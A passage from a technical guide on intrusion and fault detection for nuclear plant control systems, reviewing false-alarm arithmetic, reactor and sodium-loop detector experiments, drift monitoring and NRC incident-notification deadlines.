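The number of false alarms also depends on the unit of data the detector judges. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a large network whose detector judges every packet of data. At a false alarm rate of 0.37%, the detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can handle about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

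The plant's 526 false alarms would take one analyst about 44 hours a year at that speed, which is manageable. The number of investigations may be lower than 526, because alarms come in groups. A faulty network card that causes alarms for three hours accounts for 180 of them but needs only one investigation. The greater danger is that analysts will stop checking alarms carefully after 50 false ones in a row.

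Suppliers' figures can make this hard to see. Erbacher found several conflicting definitions of "false alarm rate" in published work. Depending on the definition, the detector in this example has a rate of:

- 0.1%, the share of normal minutes that cause an alarm;
- 98.2%, the share of alarms that are false;
- 5%, the share of attacks that the detector misses, which isn't a false alarm rate at all.

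Accuracy is even less useful. If ten minutes of a year contained attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right in 525,590 of 525,600 minutes, or 99.998% of the time. A plant should ask for the raw counts and the proportion of attacks in the test data.

That proportion is often unrealistic. In *Securing Radiation Detection Systems with an Efficient TinyML-Based IDS for Edge Devices*, Rivas Pizarro, Zaheer and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data to build a detector for radiation monitors. They reduced the most common class of records to the average size of the rarer classes. This is a reasonable way to train a classifier, but it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in service. If attacks took up half the minutes in a test, 99.9% of the example detector's alarms would be real.

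### Requiring two signals

A plant can remove most false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. Suppose a second detector watches process measurements and has the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, the probability that both give a false alarm in the same minute is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about one joint false alarm every two years. Both would detect the attack in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the attack minutes, so about 94% of joint alarms would be real.

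However, independence is a strong assumption, because one event can affect both detectors. A reactor start-up changes both the traffic and the measurements. A failing network switch can delay messages and leave the process detector with old readings. If one in 20 of the network detector's false alarms had a cause that also set off the process detector, the plant would get about 26 joint false alarms a year, and only about 26% of joint alarms would be real.

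The signals may also arrive at different times, since an intruder could spend hours on the network before touching any equipment. Staff could count a process alarm as agreement if it comes within an hour of a network alarm. But the chance of at least one false process alarm in 60 minutes is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. With 526 false network alarms a year, that would produce about 31 joint false alarms a year, even if the detectors are independent.

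Some attacks trigger only one detector. An intruder who copies files, for example, doesn't affect the pumps, so the process detector finds nothing. Agreement between detectors is therefore better for ranking alarms than for discarding them. A joint alarm might justify waking someone at night, while a single one could wait until morning. Lenz and colleagues consider combining alerts sensibly an open problem, and each extra detector needs its own training data and tuning.

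### Simple lists or learned detectors

Learned detectors are harder to set up than they appear from published results. Wolsing and colleagues compared four detectors that train only on normal data, trying up to 10,000 combinations of settings for each. They scored each combination by F1, which is 1 for a detector that finds every attack without a false alarm. On data from a water treatment testbed, a detector that learns only each sensor's normal range had a median score of 0.80 across settings and a best score of 0.82. TABOR, a more elaborate detector that also learns how long each stage of the process lasts, reached 0.79 with its best settings, but its median was 0.15.

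Researchers find the best settings by testing on recorded attacks. A plant has no such recordings, so it should expect performance closer to the median across settings. Borrowing settings from another site is little help, because on average the best settings from one testbed did no better on another than settings chosen at random.

Lenz and colleagues tried to avoid this tuning by using a large language model as the detector. Monitoring the whole water treatment process needed more than the 96 GB of memory on their machine. When they gave the model smaller parts of the process, it raised alarms almost constantly for all but one part, and the researchers couldn't work out why.

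In the gas pipeline data, one attack used a command that never occurs in normal operation. The random forest needed three examples to detect it, but a list of permitted commands would have needed none. Another attack falsified sensor readings, and the random forest kept needing more examples to improve. A list wouldn't catch that attack because the messages look legitimate, so detecting it requires a model of the process.

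This suggests starting with a list of allowed traffic and simple limits for the measurements, then adding a learned model where the relationships between sensors are too complicated to write down. Zhang recommends using learned detectors only for assistance, not to make decisions or control equipment. The case for lists is weaker where traffic is less regular, and Lenz and colleagues cite evidence that industrial networks may be less predictable than researchers have assumed.

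Most of these results come from water and gas testbeds. *A Systematic Literature Review on AI-Based Cybersecurity in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) found only 23 papers that met its criteria, though researchers have tried learned detectors at a few nuclear facilities, including Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1.

Checking the pump monitor's own network connections against a short list is enough. The monitor receives readings from the gateway, sends results to the maintenance staff, sends logs to a collector and gets the time from a clock. Any other connection should raise an alarm unless it belongs to a scheduled patch. This check can't detect false readings that arrive through the gateway, so the plant also needs a cumulative-sum test on the pump's measurements. The test should run on a separate computer, because an intruder who took over the monitor could switch off any test running on it.

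## What reactor experiments show about learned intrusion detectors

A cumulative-sum test can show that a pump's readings have changed, but not whether the cause is an intruder, a bad sensor or a worn bearing. Researchers have trained detectors to make that distinction and tested them on data from two US facilities, the small research reactor PUR-1 at Purdue University and the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) at Argonne National Laboratory, a molten-sodium loop with no reactor core. The detectors' scores on PUR-1 data are often close to perfect, but most come from tests that were easier than detecting a real attack would be.

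### A reactor trip that fails

PUR-1 has a thermal power of only 10 kW, but its instruments and controls are fully digital, so researchers can record more than 2,000 quantities from it. Working for the NRC, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, studied a case in which an operator presses the button to trip (shut down) the reactor and nothing happens. They combined eight events:

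- a normal trip;
- a trip that fails because of a cyberattack;
- a trip that fails because of a malfunction;
- false readings for one, two or three signals (three events);
- a weak or a strong flood of network traffic, known as a denial-of-service attack (two events).

The combinations produced 14 system states, one normal and 13 abnormal. For each state the researchers used up to 67 OT signals, such as neutron counts and control rod positions, and 11 IT signals, such as network traffic and processor temperature.

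Only the traffic floods were real attacks. The researchers sent extra packets across the network for 15 minutes at a time, raising traffic from about 30 packets a second to 870 or 24,000. They made the failed trips by editing recordings of normal operation, changing the trip button's signal from 0 to 1 every 20 seconds and nothing else. To falsify a signal, they pasted in readings from a genuine trip, so that the reactor seemed to shut down while it was still running.

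The detector had three levels. Level 1 used the OT signals to classify the reactor's state as normal or abnormal. Level 2 checked the IT signals for a traffic flood. If level 1 found an abnormal state, level 3 checked whether any of the OT signals were false. Each level was a random forest applied to a 20-second window of data that advanced one second at a time. The researchers used 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

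The researchers then tried an attack that wasn't in the training data, one that combined a traffic flood with false readings on two power-measuring channels. In training, the readings on those channels had always been genuine.

| Level | Attacks like those in training | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1: is the state abnormal? | Found 1,246 of 1,252; no false alarms in 37,560 normal cases | Found 1,179 of 1,540; no false alarms in 29,952 |
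| 2: is there a traffic flood? | Found all 355; no false alarms in 10,668 | Found all 557; no false alarms in 10,668 |
| 3: are signals false? | Found all 930; no errors in the other 310 | Found all 1,541, but also labelled all 5,981 other cases false |

On the new attack, level 1 missed 23% of the abnormal cases. Level 3 did no better than a program that always answers "false".

Level 2 passed the new test only after a correction. By chance, the processor had been warmer when the researchers recorded normal traffic than when they recorded the floods, and the random forest had learned to use the temperature to tell the two apart. When a new flood came while the processor was warm, the model classified everything as normal. Its earlier perfect score had not revealed the mistake, which the researchers found by inspecting the forest's decision trees to see which signals mattered.

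Simple rules might have detected many of these attacks. Even the weaker flood carried 29 times the normal traffic, so a limit of 200 packets a second would probably have caught it. A rule could also detect a failed trip by checking whether the button reads 1 while the rods stay where they are. This rule compares two signals and needs no threshold for reactor power, so it avoids the concern of Chatzidakis and colleagues that fixed thresholds would suit such changeable data poorly.

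### Cyberattack or malfunction

The Purdue team published the three-level design again in Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, which concludes that the method can distinguish cyber events from other abnormal events. The test results are the same as in the NRC report, so the paper doesn't add an independent test.

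The data show only that Level 3 learned to separate false signals from untouched ones. The recording labelled "malfunction" is an exact copy of the one labelled "trip disabled by a cyberattack", so no detector could have told them apart. If an intruder disabled the trip without falsifying any signals, the detector would classify the event as "other", just as it would a broken relay.

The researchers also tested the three levels together on six categories of event. The detector made two mistakes in 11,023 cases, but about 94% of the cases were normal operation. Only three cases were false signals without a flood and six were a flood alone, so the test is very weak evidence of how well the detector recognizes these two categories.

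Separating attacks from malfunctions would require recordings of real malfunctions, which are hard to get because equipment can fail in so many ways. Chatzidakis and colleagues list adding these recordings as future work. Until then, this kind of detector can detect that a plant's signals disagree, but people have to find out why.

### Finding the false sensor

Two other Purdue studies trained their models only on normal operation, so they needed no examples of attacks. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, trained a neural network to forecast PUR-1's neutron count, a measure of its power, five seconds ahead. In the simulated attack, the display showed the reactor shutting down when it was still at high power. The researchers first falsified only the neutron count, then also its rate of change, and then also the positions of the three control rods.

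The forecast used eight signals, some of them still genuine, so a false fall in power produced a large residual. A single limit on the residual classified 66% to 77% of the seconds in the attack recordings correctly. The researchers raised this to 93% by averaging the residual over the last 5 seconds and over the last 60 seconds, and setting a separate limit for each average. The detector still missed about 19% of the seconds with false readings, mostly at the start, when those readings were close to the true ones. It caught every false shutdown once the displayed power began to drop.

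Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, tested the opposite deception, in which the reactor shuts down but the display shows it running. They replayed 20 seconds of steady readings five times, on one to six signals. An autoencoder reconstructed nine signals in ten-second windows, and a large reconstruction error triggered an alarm. At their preferred error threshold, it classified at least 96% of the seconds correctly in every attack recording.

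Both studies used Shapley values to find the signals responsible. A Shapley value is a way, taken from game theory, to divide a result fairly among those who contributed to it. Here the result is the model's error and the contributors are the signals. For signal i out of p signals, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

S is a group of signals that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of signals in it. f(S) is the model's error when the signals in S keep their actual readings and a baseline replaces the others. The formula is a weighted sum, over every possible group, of how much signal i changes the error.

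Suppose an alarm at the feedwater pump involves only the bearing temperature and the motor current. The error is 1 with baselines for both, 5 with the real temperature, 2 with the real current and 8 with both. Then:

temperature: ½ × [(5 − 1) + (8 − 2)] = 5

current: ½ × [(2 − 1) + (8 − 5)] = 2

The two values add up to 7, the whole increase in the error, and the temperature accounts for most of it. A technician would therefore check the temperature sensor first. With all 40 of the pump's sensors, each sensor's value would be a sum of 2³⁹ terms, about 550 billion, so programs use a faster approximation.

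The choice of baseline matters because the usual one, a signal's long-term average, is far from the signal's value when the reactor is at full power. Dahm and colleagues instead held each neutron count or rod position at its value from the start of the window. Vasili and colleagues used each signal's normal behavior during a shutdown, and their method correctly marked each signal as false for 95% to 99% of the time it was false. The marking took about ten seconds to settle and continued for about ten seconds after the attack ended. This method only works when engineers know how the signals should behave, which is easier to know for a reactor trip than for a pump that is slowly wearing out.

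The forecasting study also used handwritten rules, which may be more useful to an operator because a broken rule shows which signals disagree and therefore where to look. When only the neutron count was false, every alarm broke the rule that the count must agree with its reported rate of change. When the rate was false too, no alarms broke that rule, but about a quarter broke the rule that power shouldn't vary much while the rods are still. When the rod positions were also false, 94% of the alarms broke the rule that a rod's position must match its reported movement.

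### Attacks on a recording of a sodium loop

The largest comparison of methods comes from METL, the loop that also featured in the NRC's mock safety review. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a 30-day recording from the loop to test four detection methods against 15 attack scenarios, including slow sensor drift, delayed signals and false valve movements. Each scenario was run at five strengths, from 1% to 100% of a maximum, for a total of 300 experiments.

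| Method | What it looks for | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Sudden changes in a sensor's statistics, such as its average or spread | 0.785 |
| Forecasting network | Readings that differ from the forecast | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | Pairs of sensors that stop moving together as usual | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Readings that the network can't rebuild well | 0.580 |

The simplest method performed best. It mostly keeps running statistics for each sensor, and neither neural network performed nearly as well. Simple methods also did well on the water treatment testbed.

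The researchers made all the attacks by altering copies of the recorded data, because their software was too slow to simulate attacks live as they had planned. They therefore knew exactly what each sensor would have shown without the attack, but nothing in the control loop could react to the false readings. If an intruder falsified a flow reading in a working plant, a controller might change the pump's speed, which would change the temperatures. Recorded data can't show whether such reactions would help a detector or confuse it.

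The researchers also used the attacks to choose which sensors to watch. Of 11,899 available data points, they kept 214 that were targets of the scenarios or related to them. A plant wouldn't know the targets in advance and would have to watch many more.

*A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's longer account, gives the same four averages to three decimal places, but for 243 experiments and 12 scenarios. Adding three scenarios would almost certainly have changed at least one average, so the published averages probably come from the smaller set. The shorter paper also describes coordinated attacks on several sites as the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.739, although it gives a higher AUC, 0.903, for attacks that break physical relationships. The ranking of the methods may well be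 right, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

### What an AUC of 0.785 means

A detector of this kind gives each moment a score, and staff choose the threshold score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Researchers plot the share of attack readings caught against the share of normal readings flagged at every threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC is the area under it.

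The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reading from an attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reading from normal operation. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. With an AUC of 0.785, this detector scores the attack reading higher in nearly four out of five such pairs.

An operator can't read a detection rate or a false alarm rate from this number, because both depend on the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores for normal and attack readings follow two bell curves with the same spread. METL's data had one reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and an AUC of 0.785 would then allow choices like these:

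| Normal readings flagged | False flags a day | Attack readings caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 2% |
| 5% | 144 | 30% |
| 70% | 2,020 | 95% |

The middle row is close to what the researchers intended, since they set the change-point threshold at the 95th percentile, which about 5% of readings exceed.

However, the detector doesn't have to flag every reading taken during an attack. An hour-long attack would cover 120 readings and cause about 36 flags, while a normal hour would cause about six. Counting flags over an hour would therefore distinguish an attack from normal operation much better than any single reading could, unless the false flags also came in bursts, as they often do.

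Blakely and colleagues suggest that attacks detected with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 are clear enough for an automated response. That range seems too low for a nuclear plant. With 144 false flags a day, an automated response would repeatedly interrupt equipment that was working properly.

The AUC also varied around the average, from 0 to 1 in single experiments. Change-point detection averaged 0.890 against rapid false switching of valves, but below 0.5 against an attack that gradually made sensor readings less precise.

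### Overlap between training and test data

A test is only convincing if the detector hasn't trained on nearly the same data. In the NRC study, neighbouring 20-second pieces shared 19 seconds. If the researchers shuffled the pieces before dividing them into training and test sets, each test piece had an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data, so the detector could do well by memorising that data.

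Even without shuffling, the attacks were very similar. The study's abnormal OT data amount to four versions of one 26-minute recording, and the researchers pasted the same false curves into each. The new attack was the only real test of whether the detector had learned something general, and the detector scored lower on it.

Vasili and colleagues divided their data more carefully. They used 34 complete reactor runs, from start-up to shutdown, for training, 10 for choosing settings and 3 for testing, so no run appeared in two groups. But the attacks took place during rapid shutdowns, and the team had only 24 recordings of those. They used 20 for further training and 4 for validation, which apparently left none for an independent test. The replayed signal was also unusually easy to recognise. Real sensor noise almost never repeats exactly, so a short program that looked for identical 20-second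 blocks could probably have found the replay.

At METL, the problem may lie with the normal data. Blakely and colleagues report that the normal readings used for comparison came from stored pieces of the training data. A model usually fits data it has trained on better than new data, so part of the AUC could reflect that difference rather than the attack.

That could explain why the strength of an attack had little effect on detection. The strongest version of each attack was 100 times the size of the weakest, yet two kinds of attack became slightly harder to detect as they grew. The researchers think instead that an attack is either above a detector's threshold or below it, so more strength adds little. Running the same detectors on new, unaltered data would show which explanation is right, because high scores there too would mean the detectors were reacting to the date of the data rather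 than to the attack.

### False alarm rates

None of these experiments measured false alarms over months of continuous operation, but their results allow rough estimates. The estimates in the table are for detectors that run all day and make decisions as often as they did in their experiments.

| Detector | Normal decisions flagged | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| PUR-1, level 1 | None in 37,560 | Up to about 7 |
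| PUR-1, forecasting network | 0.8% | About 700 |
| PUR-1, autoencoder | About 3% | About 2,600 |
| METL, change-point detection | About 5%, from its threshold | About 144 |

Each of the three PUR-1 detectors makes a decision every second, or 86,400 a day. The first row is above zero because the test lasted 37,560 seconds, less than ten and a half hours, which is too short to rule out seven false alarms a day at 95% confidence.

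Because false alarms come in groups, staff might investigate far fewer than 700 events a day. Even so, the forecasting network would give false alarms for a total of almost 12 minutes a day, and the autoencoder for 43. By the base-rate calculation, nearly all alarms would be false.

The test data were also cleaner than the data a detector in a plant would have to handle. PUR-1's raw recordings contained about 110,000 outliers, some perhaps caused by a bubble touching a temperature sensor. Nearly all occurred while the reactor was running, although running time made up only 5.6% of the data. For the NRC study, the researchers removed the stretches with serious defects before they built their datasets.

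### Attackers who know about the detector

The PUR-1 experiments assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. A capable intruder who spent weeks on the network might well find out about it and could then try to evade it.

The METL study shows that simple changes to sensor data may be enough to mislead a detector. In one scenario, the attacker rounded the readings, so that 23.47291 °C became 23.5 °C, and added some random noise. Change-point detection detects small statistical changes, and rounding removes many of them. The altered data therefore looked less anomalous than the genuine data, and the AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. The forecasting network did better, with an AUC of 0.689, so using two different methods gives some protection.

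As Dahm and colleagues recount, Mo and Sinopoli proved in 2009 that replaying sensor readings from steady operation can make a standard statistical test almost useless, because the old readings have the same statistics as the new ones. Their remedy was a watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands. The detector checks that the sensors respond to this signal. A replayed recording contains the response to an old signal, so it fails the check. The watermark makes control slightly worse because it constantly disturbs the process. A plant might accept this for a valve in a cooling-water system but would be reluctant to do it in a reactor.

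The two Purdue studies that looked for false sensors didn't need a watermark, because in both the attacker left alone the three signals that report whether each control rod is moving. Vasili and colleagues did this on purpose, so that the detector could compare the false readings with genuine ones. If an attacker falsified those signals too and made everything agree, there would be no contradictions to detect. At the feedwater pump, the technician's handheld meter would still give an independent reading.

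An attacker can also stay hidden by introducing only small errors. Dahm and colleagues define ε as the smallest falsification their detector can find and ε_H as the smallest that does harm. The detector is good enough if ε is smaller than ε_H, because any harmful falsification is then large enough to detect. This requirement is sensible, but nobody has measured ε_H for these attacks. The researchers also left slow drift for later work, although it is the obvious choice for a patient attacker.

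### From a research reactor to a power reactor

PUR-1 can show things that a simulator can't, because its sensors are noisy, its operators have different habits, and its recordings have gaps. The mistake with the processor temperature came from real equipment, and a clean simulation would probably never have revealed it. Purdue has published code and data for the forecasting and replay studies, so other researchers can check those results.

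But PUR-1 is very small. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 MW of heat, 300,000 times as much. PUR-1 sits in a pool of water and generates no electricity, so it has no steam generators, turbine or feedwater pumps. METL has pumps and hot, flowing metal, but no nuclear reaction. Neither facility has the thousands of connected signals of a commercial plant, where a change in one system can disturb several others.

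The NRC study also has only 200,000 seconds (about 56 hours) of normal OT data, collected in short runs over less than a year, while a power reactor's 18-month fuel cycle lasts about 13,000 hours. The composition of a power reactor's fuel changes during the cycle, but PUR-1's power is so low that its fuel hardly changes. None of these experiments trained a detector on one fuel cycle and tested it on the next, so they can't show how long a detector would remain accurate.

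None of these experiments moved a trained detector from one facility to another. Chatzidakis and colleagues assumed from the start that this wouldn't work, because the quirks in PUR-1's data depend heavily on how its equipment is set up. Each plant would therefore have to train its own detector, and probably retrain it after replacing major equipment.

A plant that wants to try a learned detector on its feedwater pump can still learn a lot from these studies about how to test it. It should keep whole months of data out of the training set and test the detector on at least one kind of attack absent from the training data. It should also run a few handwritten rules on the same data, since a learned detector that can't outperform them isn't worth the extra software. Engineers should check which signals the detector relies on before they trust a perfect score.

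The plant would then have to decide what score is good enough. Chatzidakis and colleagues found no agreed technical basis for setting acceptable performance at a nuclear facility. A false alarm at the pump takes up perhaps an hour of a technician's time, while a missed attack could destroy a pump or force a reactor shutdown, so each plant can at least estimate the trade-off for itself.

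## Monitoring a model in service and responding to suspected tampering

Acceptance tests measure a learned model's performance only on the test data. In service, drift, a failing sensor or an intruder can make the model's outputs wrong without causing an error message, so staff have to monitor the model as well as the plant equipment.

### What to record

CISA advises owners to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with the time of each, so that they can audit it and investigate incidents. For the pump monitor, a useful log would contain:

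| Record | What staff can check with it later |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the 40 readings as the model received them | Whether the data changed between the historian and the model |
| Outputs: the predictions, the error score and the assessment | When the answers began to change |
| Model version, with its alarm threshold and library versions | Whether an update or a patch came just before the change |
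| File hash, the short fingerprint of the model file | Whether anyone has altered or replaced the file |
| Operator action: what staff did and what they found | Whether the assessment was right |

Logging 40 readings and 40 predictions a minute, at four bytes each, takes about 168 MB a year, so the plant can easily keep all of it. The log should be on a separate computer, where the monitor can add records but can't change old ones. CISA also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise staff may not be able to tell whether an inspection request came from the model or a technician.

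The monitor can compute the hash each time it loads the model, but an intruder who controls the monitor could make it report the old hash. Staff should therefore sometimes copy the file to another computer and compute the hash there.

### Data drift and model drift

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two ways a model can become outdated. In data drift, the original data no longer represent the data the model receives. In model drift, the model no longer faithfully represents the thing it models. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, data drift is a change in P(X), the probability of each combination of inputs. Model drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome for given inputs.

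| Cause | Effect at the feedwater pump | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal cooling water | Warm water in August cools the bearing oil less than it did in the winter training data | Data |
| New fuel cycle | The plant starts up through power levels that the model has not met for months, and some relationships between readings change | Often both |
| Replaced pump | The new pump draws less current for the same flow | Model |
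| Recalibrated sensor | The same real flow now gives a different reading | Model |

The kind of drift can depend on which sensors the model uses. If cooling-water temperature is an input, a hot August causes data drift. If it isn't, the bearing gets hotter while every other input stays the same, and the monitor registers this as model drift.

A model's inputs can change considerably over a fuel cycle. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*, simulated a leak in a reactor coolant pump at the beginning, middle and end of a cycle, because they lacked experimental data. At full power, the boron dissolved in the coolant to absorb neutrons fell from about 1,198 parts per million to 206 over the cycle. For leaks of up to five gallons a minute, the measurement that tracked the leak most closely was the level in one surge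 tank at the beginning of the cycle and the return flow of cooling water at the end. As the leak grew, some bearing temperatures fell at the beginning of the cycle but rose in the middle. A model trained only on the first few months could therefore misread a leak a year later, although the exact pattern may differ in a real plant.

### A test for changed inputs

The population stability index compares how often a reading falls into each of several ranges now with how often it did in the training data:

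index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Engineers could divide the cooling-water temperatures in the training data into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the readings, and then check what share of the readings from a week in August falls in each range.

| Temperature | Training data | August week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 °C | 25% | 5% | 0.322 |
| 10 to 15 °C | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
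| 15 to 20 °C | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Above 20 °C | 25% | 50% | 0.173 |

The index is about 0.56. Banks use it to check credit-scoring models and often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. A plant should set its own limit by calculating the index for ordinary weeks in its records. The usual tests of statistical significance would be less helpful because a week has 10,080 readings and neighbouring ones are nearly the same, so the tests would flag almost every week.

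The plant can calculate the index every week without knowing the pump's true condition. But a high value doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since the model may still work well with warm water. The model could also be wrong when the index is low. After a pump replacement, for example, flow and motor current could each stay within their usual ranges while the relationship between them changed.

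### A test for changed error

To find out whether the model is making more mistakes, staff have to inspect the pump and compare what they find with the model's assessments. A cumulative-sum test would detect that the residuals have grown, but this alone doesn't show that the model is at fault, because residuals also grow when the model is working properly and the pump is failing.

Suppose the monitor missed 5% of faults in its acceptance tests, and the pump develops a real fault once every two years. After ten years the plant has five confirmed faults. If the miss rate is still 5%, the chance that the monitor missed two or more of them is

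1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 2.3%.

Two misses would therefore be good evidence that the model has become worse. However, if the miss rate had risen to 30%, the chance of two or more misses would still be only about 47%. Because a reliable pump has few faults, the plant would probably not have noticed a sixfold increase in the miss rate after ten years.

False alarms are much easier to count than missed faults, because an inspection follows each alarm. Technicians find missed faults only if they also inspect the pump when the model reports "normal". Keeping the three-monthly inspections gives the plant four confirmed outcomes a year, most of them showing no fault. Pooling results from other plants would help if their pumps and sensors were similar enough.

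### Why drift, faults and attacks look alike

If the flow reading rises 4% above the model's prediction, the relationship between flow and the other readings may have changed, the sensor may be failing, or an intruder may be adding 4% to each value. The historian could record the same numbers in all three cases.

*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports that researchers in several attempts to build learned detectors concluded that most techniques can't distinguish a fault from an attack. The paper argues that mistaking a fault for an attack may shut a plant down unnecessarily for hours, and that mistaking an attack for a fault will lead operators to underestimate the damage. Dahm and colleagues had the same difficulty at PUR-1, where the data for a malfunction were a copy of the data for an attack.

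Finding the responsible sensor is easier than finding the cause. *Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (Shaer, 2024) treats attacks on building heating and cooling systems as a form of drift. When the model's accuracy falls, the method replaces each input in turn with a representative value from the training data to identify which inputs have drifted. At the feedwater pump, this could direct a technician to the flow sensor, but the technician would still have to work out what had happened to it.

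Independent measurements help more. *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit* (2023) tested diagnostic methods on a simulated plant with false feedwater flow and steam generator level readings, within roughly 10% of normal. One method was right in most cases but missed an attack that resembled the simulator's ordinary noise. A slower method always gave the right diagnosis unless the attack affected every sensor channel at once. With only ten test problems, these results are suggestive at most. The paper recommends having a few analogue sensors that an attacker can't hack, enough to check that mass and energy balance.

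### A sequence for deciding

When the monitor's behaviour changes, maintenance staff should go back to the fixed alarms and inspections while others investigate. The investigation can then follow five steps:

1. Verify the file hash. Staff compare the model file, threshold and settings with the signed package. A mismatch that no approved update explains is a sign of tampering. A match means only that the file is the right one, since false inputs don't change it.
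2. Compare redundant and independent sensors. Operators already find bad instruments by comparing channels that measure the same quantity. Two sensors that share a cabinet or a calibration tool can be wrong together, so at least one measurement should share nothing with the suspect one.
3. Check maintenance records. Staff look for a calibration, a new part or a change in operation whose time, size and direction all fit the shift. They should also speak to the person who did the work, because an intruder on the business network could forge a work order.
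4. Inspect network logs. Unexplained logins, new connections and changed settings matter most, especially just before the shift.
5. Judge. Staff write down the likeliest cause, the evidence against it and who made the decision.

The combinations in this table would usually lead to these judgements:

| File hash | Independent measurement | Records and logs | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Agrees with the suspect reading | Known work or a plant change explains the shift | Drift |
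| Matches | Contradicts the reading | No unexplained activity, and the sensor fails a bench test | Sensor fault |
| Matches | Contradicts the reading | Unexplained login or changed setting | Suspected attack |
| Doesn't match | Either | No approved update | Suspected attack |

Some cases will fit none of these rows. The plant should then leave the monitor out of service and continue to treat an attack as possible, because clean logs don't rule out physical tampering with the sensor.

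### The pump after a recalibration

For example, the flow reading at the feedwater pump might rise from 480 to 500 kg/s while the model still predicts about 480 kg/s from the other readings. The model then reports "inspect".

The file hash matches. A technician clamps an ultrasonic meter, accurate to within 2%, onto the pipe and gets 503 kg/s. The real flow is therefore between about 493 and 513 kg/s, which fits the new reading but not the old one. According to the maintenance records, a colleague recalibrated the sensor that morning after finding that it read 4% low. The network logs contain only the usual connections.

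This is model drift. Recalibration made the sensor more accurate but made the model less accurate, because the model learned from the old calibration. The work order alone would not have been enough to establish this, since a faulty or compromised calibration tool could have left the sensor reading incorrectly. The monitor stays out of service until the plant has tested a version that suits the new calibration.

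### The pump after an unexplained shift

Some months later, with that version installed, the reading jumps from 500 to 520 kg/s at 2:10 on a Sunday morning. The hash matches again. This time the ultrasonic meter gives 498 kg/s, so the real flow is at most about 508 and the reading is false. Nobody has worked on the sensor.

The technician can narrow this down by measuring the sensor's output. Suppose the sensor sends 4 milliamps at no flow and 20 milliamps at 800 kg/s. A flow of 500 kg/s should give 4 + 16 × 500/800 = 14.0 milliamps, and 520 kg/s should give 14.4. The technician measures 14.0, so the sensor is working and the value must have changed between the sensor and the historian.

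The logs show that an engineer's account was used at 2:08 to change the scaling that converts the current into a flow. The engineer was at home and knows nothing about the change. Staff should treat the event as a suspected attack, although an automated job running under the account could still have made the change.

If the technician had measured 14.4 milliamps, the problem would have been in the sensor. Staff would then have compared its settings with the last calibration record. Settings that differed from the record, with no work order to explain the difference, would suggest that someone had changed them. A wrong output with the correct settings would suggest a failed part.

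### Responding to a suspected attack

The control room needs to know about suspected tampering at once, because a plant may also use feedwater flow to control the water level in the steam generators and to calculate reactor power. Maintenance staff keep using the fallback and inspect the pump soon, since any "normal" result after the last trustworthy check could be wrong.

Staff then preserve the evidence. They disconnect the monitor from the network but leave it switched on, because a restart erases its memory. Specialists copy the memory and the drive, compute hashes of the copies, and save the historian data and network logs before the systems overwrite them. They treat the computer with the altered scaling the same way, but if it also serves plant control, the operators have to decide when it is safe to disconnect it. Staff patch or reinstall software only after the copies are complete.

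Meanwhile, the plant may have to notify the NRC. eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* gives the text of 10 CFR 73.77, which sets these deadlines:

| Deadline after discovery or receipt of information | What the plant must report or record |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A cyberattack that harmed a safety, security or emergency preparedness function |
| 4 hours | A cyberattack that could have harmed one; a suspected or actual attack by someone with physical or electronic access to protected systems |
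| 8 hours | Signs that someone may be gathering intelligence for an attack or planning one |
| 24 hours | Weaknesses and failures in the cybersecurity programme, in the plant's own corrective action records |

The plant must also call within four hours of telling another agency, such as the FBI, about a related event that it would not otherwise have to report. It makes these notifications by telephone. It also sends a written report within 60 days if the event involves actual or potential harm or a suspected insider. The plant doesn't have to finish its investigation before notifying, because it can retract a notification by telephone if the event turns out not to qualify.

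The misused account in the feedwater pump case could mean an insider was involved. If the altered computer falls under the plant's cybersecurity rule, the four-hour deadline probably applies. If someone tampered only with an advisory monitor that isn't a critical digital asset, the plant might not have to report it. The NRC accepts either its own Regulatory Guide 5.83 or the industry's NEI 15-09 as a method for classifying such cases.

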